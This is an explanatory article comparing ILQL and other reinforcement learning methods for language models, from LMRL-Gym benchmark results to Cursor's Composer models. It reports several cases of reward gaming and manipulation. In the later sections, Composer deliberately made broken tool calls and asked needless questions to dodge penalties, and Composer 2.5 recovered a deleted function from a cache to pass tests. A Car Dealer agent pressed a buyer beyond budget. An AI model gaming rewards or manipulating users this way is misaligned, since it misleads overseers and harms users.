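| Text-Nav | 53.7 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 | 67.5 |
| Text-Nav, partly hidden | 49.7 | 60.5 | 71.6 | 83.7 | 85.5 | 40.2 |
| Wordle | 79.9 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 | 15.4 |
| Chess | 47.2 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 48.0 | 0 |
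| Endgames | 35.1 | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 | 0 |
| Twenty Questions | 57.1 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 | 95.7 |
| Guess My City | 30.0 | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 | 92.3 |
| Car Dealer | 44.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 53.5 |

These figures come from the 2023 preprint. Abdulhai and colleagues published a later version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, and its tables may differ. The scale can also make an agent look better than it is. About a quarter of ILQL's chess moves were illegal, and its score of 47.3 looks close to average only because the worst possible return, −401, is so far below the average.

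### Where ILQL won and lost

ILQL beats Monte Carlo learning by about 24 points in both versions of Maze, and by 20 and 12 points in the two versions of Text-Nav. These are the tasks whose data most clearly calls for stitching. In Wordle, ILQL leads by 2.8 points, or about a tenth of a guess, which is similar to its lead in the earlier experiment with human games.

In the three dialogue tasks, the order reverses. Monte Carlo learning needs 0.3 fewer questions than ILQL in Twenty Questions and 1.3 fewer in Guess My City. In Car Dealer, ILQL scores only slightly better than plain fine-tuning and worse than filtering. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that full value learning with Bellman backups may be harder to scale to complex text. Hidden information alone does not explain the reversal well, because ILQL keeps its lead in the partly hidden maze. The variety of wording may explain it better,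 because it makes equivalent histories harder for a network to recognise than they are in a maze.

The settings may also explain part of the reversal. ILQL ran with τ = 0.99 in Maze but only 0.7 in the dialogue tasks, which brings it closer to one-step improvement. In the dialogue tasks it also used β = 4, compared with 16 for Monte Carlo learning, so its values had less influence on the text. In the Visual Dialogue experiment with the yes/no penalty, raising β from 4 to 16 at τ = 0.7 improved ILQL's score from −6.65 to −5.69. These settings cannot fully explain the reversal, since ILQL won Text-Nav with the same τ and a lower β than Monte Carlo learning, but they do make the dialogue results weaker evidence against multi-step improvement.

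PPO's results are mixed too. In Endgames, it won 88% of games, against 69% for Monte Carlo learning and 57% for ILQL. Better data alone doesn't explain this lead, because a model that imitated the games PPO had collected won at most 41%. In Maze, PPO sometimes improved for a while and then collapsed, and the researchers could not identify why. They also limited it to fewer than 100,000 samples. A longer or more stable run might have overtaken ILQL, so the benchmark doesn't settle how offline learning compares with online learning in general.

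The 2023 version of GPT-4 did best in the two guessing games and scored 0 in both forms of chess. The researchers point out that the simulated partners in the guessing games were trained on data from a related model, GPT-3.5, which may have favoured GPT-4. Sixteen human raters found the simulated conversations about as natural as GPT's own, giving at least a middling score to 59% of the Monte Carlo agent's conversations and 56% of GPT's.

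In one sample conversation from Car Dealer, a Monte Carlo agent refuses every request for a discount until a buyer with a budget of $70,000 agrees to pay $75,000. Abdulhai and colleagues warned that people could use this kind of training for persuasion, manipulation and addictive engagement on a large scale. Williams, Carroll and colleagues later argued in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025) that training a model on users' approval gives it an incentive to manipulate or deceive susceptible users.

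## How the work compares with later models trained by reinforcement learning

After ILQL, reinforcement learning became a standard part of training large language models, but most developers used a different kind. The methods differ in whether the model learns from recorded data or from text it has just generated, whether they estimate values or adjust the policy directly, and whether a task ends after one response or continues over several exchanges.

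ILQL estimates values from recorded data, and Snell and colleagues designed it with multi-turn tasks in mind. Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor described in March 2026, also works over many turns, but its training updates the policy directly and generates new episodes throughout. Snell is one of its many authors, as is Ashvin Nair, who helped develop IQL.

### Training on preferences

Preference training, or RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), spread first. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO uses the scores to adjust the language model. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). PPO learns from these new responses, although the human judgements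 are recorded. It usually trains a value function too, but only to judge whether a response did better than expected, whereas ILQL uses its values to choose tokens.

Rafailov and colleagues removed both the reward model and the new responses in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO. Their derivation starts from the same trade-off as ILQL's sampling rule, between earning reward and staying close to an existing model. For a whole response *y* to a prompt *x*, the best policy under that trade-off satisfies

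R(*x*, *y*) = λ · log(π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)) + a term that depends only on *x*

where π_ref is the starting model and λ is the price of departing from it. The last term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. A recorded preference can therefore train the policy directly, by raising this log-ratio for the preferred response relative to the rejected one. DPO shares ILQL's reliance on recorded data, but in its usual form it treats each response as complete and never estimates how a remark will affect the conversation three turns later.

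### Levine's case for offline learning

Levine wrote the essay *Offline RL and Large Language Models* soon after ChatGPT's release. In it, he distinguished satisfying a user's preferences from pursuing a goal through a series of actions. He observed that ChatGPT gave compelling answers but almost never asked a clarifying question.

Levine starts from the idea that a language model is a model of people, because it predicts which keys they will press. An agent that deals with people needs such predictions, either for planning, as in CALM's rollouts, or as the basis of a value function. Reinforcement learning would supply the goal. One of his examples is a tutor rewarded according to the student's score on an exam after the lesson, a goal no one could express as a preference between two replies.

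Levine argued for using recorded data because reinforcement learning can require an impractical amount of interaction. He thought this was reasonable for training one very general model at great expense, but not for every separate application. People already perform most of the tasks in question, however imperfectly, and leave records. He imagined a friendly support worker who puts an irate customer in a good mood but then gets the answer wrong, and a less charming one who can fix display drivers. An agent that learned values from records of both could calm the customer and then fix the problem, even if neither worker ever managed both. Combining parts of different recorded conversations in this way is called stitching, and it depends on the pretrained model already representing something like the customer's mood.

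Levine acknowledged that much of a conversation's state is hidden in the speakers' heads, and he didn't know how far pretraining would reduce the data that reinforcement learning needs. His group had worked with tens of thousands of interactions, but some tasks might offer only a handful of dialogues. One-step improvement later beat ILQL in all three of LMRL-Gym's dialogue tasks, which suggests that these doubts were justified.

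### Answers that a program can check

Much of the later work fits the exception Levine allowed, one general model trained at great expense. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, on problems whose answers a program could check, such as math problems with known answers or coding problems with tests. Its average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

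The algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), is a policy-gradient method without a value network. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and each answer's advantage comes from comparing its reward with the rest of the group:

A_i = (*r*_i − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. These tasks are single-turn no matter how long the model reasons, because nobody replies before the answer is complete.

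New episodes can also partly replace the Bellman backups in ILQL. In the toy example, one-step improvement undervalued the risky opening because it judged that opening by other agents' second choices. An online learner that kept trying the risky opening would collect episodes with its own, better second choices. Once it took the action worth 10 in more than 40% of those episodes, the risky opening would earn more on average than the safe one, and the learner could switch to it.

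In 2022, the Berkeley group objected to online learning because each new episode required either a person's time or a simulated person whose realism was doubtful. A program that checks answers removes both problems, since another attempt requires only computation. Software environments extend this to multi-turn tasks, because a computer responds to each command as it would in real use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, give this as one reason why reinforcement learning works so well for coding. They add that this advantage doesn't extend to the person directing the agent, who is much harder to simulate than the computer. The 2022 objection therefore still applies to tutoring, negotiation and customer support, where success depends on how people react.

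| Method | Training data | What it learns | Usual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | Recorded episodes | Values, added to a fine-tuned model | Multi-turn |
| RLHF with PPO | New responses | Policy | Single-turn |
| DPO | Recorded comparisons | Policy | Single-turn |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | New answers | Policy | Single-turn |
| Composer 2 | New episodes | Policy | Multi-turn |

### Value-based methods after ILQL

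Some researchers continued to work on value-based methods. In *Q-SFT*, Hong, Dragan and Levine proposed two reasons why methods like ILQL often did no better than fine-tuning on language tasks. Q-learning fits its estimates to targets that change during training, which seems to become less stable in large networks. Its value heads also start from scratch, so the token probabilities learned in pretraining go unused.

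Their remedy is to store values as probabilities. They scale rewards so that an episode's total never exceeds 1, which puts every value between 0 and 1. They then fine-tune with a weighted loss. If the recorded token *a* has target value *w*, the loss is

L = −average of (*w* · log p(*a* | *h*) + (1 − *w*)/(*N* − 1) · Σ log p(*a*′ | *h*))

where *N* is the size of the vocabulary and the sum runs over all the other tokens. With *w* = 1 this is ordinary fine-tuning. With a lower *w*, some of the probability moves away from the recorded token and spreads thinly over the rest. The model ends up giving each token a probability of roughly its value times its frequency in the data, so dividing by the frequency recovers the value. The Bellman backup does exactly that:

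*w* = *r* + γ · (the highest p(*a*′ | *h*′) / π_β(*a*′ | *h*′) over next tokens *a*′)

In the toy example, with rewards divided by 10, the good action at the second choice has a value of 1 and makes up 10% of the data. With a large vocabulary, its learned probability is about 0.1, and the bad action's is near 0. Dividing the good action's learned probability by its share of the data (0.1 / 0.1) gives 1, and the backup passes this full value to the risky opening.

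When generating text, Q-SFT multiplies the fine-tuned model's probability by exp(β · p), where p is the learned probability without the division. This raises the probability of a good but rare action much less than its value warrants. In this case, the exponent is a tenth of what the action's value would give. Hong, Dragan and Levine prove that the learned probability never exceeds the true value for actions whose value is not negligible. Although its loss is simple, Q-SFT still needs a separate fine-tuned model and a slowly updated copy to compute the targets.

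The experiments used a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 for the text tasks and LLaVA-1.6, which also takes images, for the household tasks in ALFWorld. The ALFWorld figures below are unweighted averages over six kinds of task.

| Task | Fine-tuning | ILQL | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, average return | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Wordle, average return | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 |
| Twenty Questions, average return | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 |
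| ALFWorld, success rate | 13.7% | 9.5% | 22.0% |

ILQL matched Q-SFT on Wordle. The researchers started from random weights for Wordle and chess, so Q-SFT had no pretrained knowledge to preserve. Its clearest gain came on ALFWorld, where it started from a pretrained model and ILQL scored below plain fine-tuning. This pattern fits the explanation that Q-SFT benefits from preserving pretrained knowledge. A further test on Twenty Questions with a tenth of the data also fits, since Q-SFT scored well above ILQL on GPT-2 models two and five times larger. But ILQL's scores vary considerably with its settings, so tuning may account for part of the gap.

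Hong, Dragan and Levine draw on Snell's research. They discuss ILQL's value heads, use ILQL as a baseline, and take their Wordle data from the ILQL work and their language games from LMRL-Gym.

Two papers from 2025 apply Bellman methods to larger models. In *Digi-Q*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues trained an agent to operate Android phones from recorded interactions. They fine-tuned a vision-language model, froze it, and learned Q-values from its internal features. They then trained the policy to imitate the highest-valued of several candidate actions, and it did 21.2% better than the best earlier method in their comparison. In *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues treated a language model's token scores as Q-values and fitted one Bellman equation to each whole answer. On mathematics problems, this matched or beat PPO and GRPO with models of up to 7 billion parameters.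 Because the method learned from newly generated answers, the results are stronger evidence for value learning than for learning from recorded data.

### Composer 2

Snell later studied how much a model gains from extra computation while answering, in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), written with Lee, Xu and Kumar. Choosing the method based on each question's difficulty made that computation more than four times as efficient as sampling many answers and picking the best.

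Composer 2 is a much larger project. Cursor's research team started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active per token. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team first trained it further, mainly on code, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks. In each episode, the agent receives a request and a codebase in an environment built to resemble a real Cursor session. It reads and edits files, runs commands, and searches, seeing the result of each step before taking the next.

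The algorithm is related to GRPO. The model attempts each task several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. The team leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it can make trivial differences in style count as much as correctness. Suppose eight attempts all solve a task, but four earn 1.00 and four earn 0.99 because they were slightly longer. Dividing by the standard deviation would give the shorter attempts an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1, the same as if four attempts had succeeded and four had failed.

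Composer 2 differs most from ILQL in how it treats old data. ILQL trains entirely on data from other policies. Composer 2 generates episodes and updates its weights at the same time, so a long episode may begin under one version of the model and finish under another. The team regards this as a source of instability and tries to reduce it by sending new weights to the machines even in the middle of an episode. The team also never trains the model on the same task twice.

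Composer 2 and ILQL also assign credit differently. ILQL would try to estimate how much each token contributed, whereas Composer 2's training applies the final reward to every token the model produced and relies on averages over a very large number of attempts to distinguish their contributions. Those tokens include the summaries that Composer 2 writes and continues from when an episode exceeds its context window. A summary that loses essential information tends to appear in failed attempts and so becomes less likely.

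The reward covers correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, with additional terms for communication and penalties for habits such as leaving items on a to-do list unfinished. A further penalty discourages unnecessary effort:

C(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

Here *x* combines the tokens, tool calls and turns used, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the penalty curve. Each extra unit of effort adds (1 + *kx*)^(−*q*) to the penalty, so with *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5 the hundredth unit adds a tenth as much as the first. The agent learns to be quick on easy tasks without giving up on long ones. The team still had to watch for unwanted behaviour and add rewards to discourage it. At one stage the model began writing long chains of reasoning in code comments.

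| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 1.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 44.2 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 65.9 | 73.7 | 76.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 47.9 | 61.7 | 66.5 |

These scores come from Cursor's own test setup. The gain over Kimi K2.5 is largest on CursorBench, which the company built from its engineers' coding sessions. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain nearly disappears when measured against the 73.0 that Kimi's developers reported. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of further pretraining from those of reinforcement learning. However, a separate measurement shows performance rising during reinforcement learning, both on average and for the best of several attempts. The rise in the best attempt matters because several researchers have argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model repeat solutions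 it could already find.

Composer 2 and ILQL share some features, including a KL term and the aim of acting well over many steps. But KL terms are standard in this field, and the Cursor team presents its algorithm as a development of earlier policy-gradient work. Having authors in common with ILQL doesn't make Composer 2 a descendant of it. Composer 2's success also doesn't show that value learning would have failed at the same task, since nobody has compared the two approaches on a model of this size with the same data and computing budget.

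### Live users and later models

Cursor also trains on live interactions. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle in which the company releases a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens from its use, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it before the next release. Cursor keeps the cycle to about five hours so that the data comes from nearly the same model it is training, because older data would make a noisy objective even harder to learn from. In a trial with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

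Cursor uses online learning with people, which seemed too expensive in 2022. It can do this because its customers supply the interactions as they work. A research group, or a company with a few hundred support calls a week, is still in the position Levine described.

Live rewards created their own problems. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by deliberately making a broken call when it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Abdulhai and colleagues had wanted agents that ask more questions, but Composer's reason for asking them had little to do with finding out what the user wanted.

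Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026, built on the same Kimi model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports 25 times as many synthetic tasks, including some in which the agent has to rebuild a deleted feature and is rewarded for passing the existing tests. The model sometimes bypassed the intended work, once by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor also changed how it assigns credit. In an episode with hundreds of tool calls, a single bad call hardly affects the final reward, so Cursor inserts a short hint at that point, measures how the hint changes the model's probabilities, and trains the model to reproduce that change without the hint. This is a different way to address the problem that ILQL's token values were meant to solve.

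SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and the newest models carry the Grok name. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a longer reinforcement learning run, weighted towards problems that take many hours. These models also use recorded interactions. For Grok 4.5, released in July, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* lists trillions of tokens of Cursor's data, including records of developers working with agents. Cursor says the model learns from these records and from existing software, and mentions no rewards attached to the records. By that description, they are closer to the fine-tuning data of 2022 than to the reward-labelled episodes that ILQL needs.
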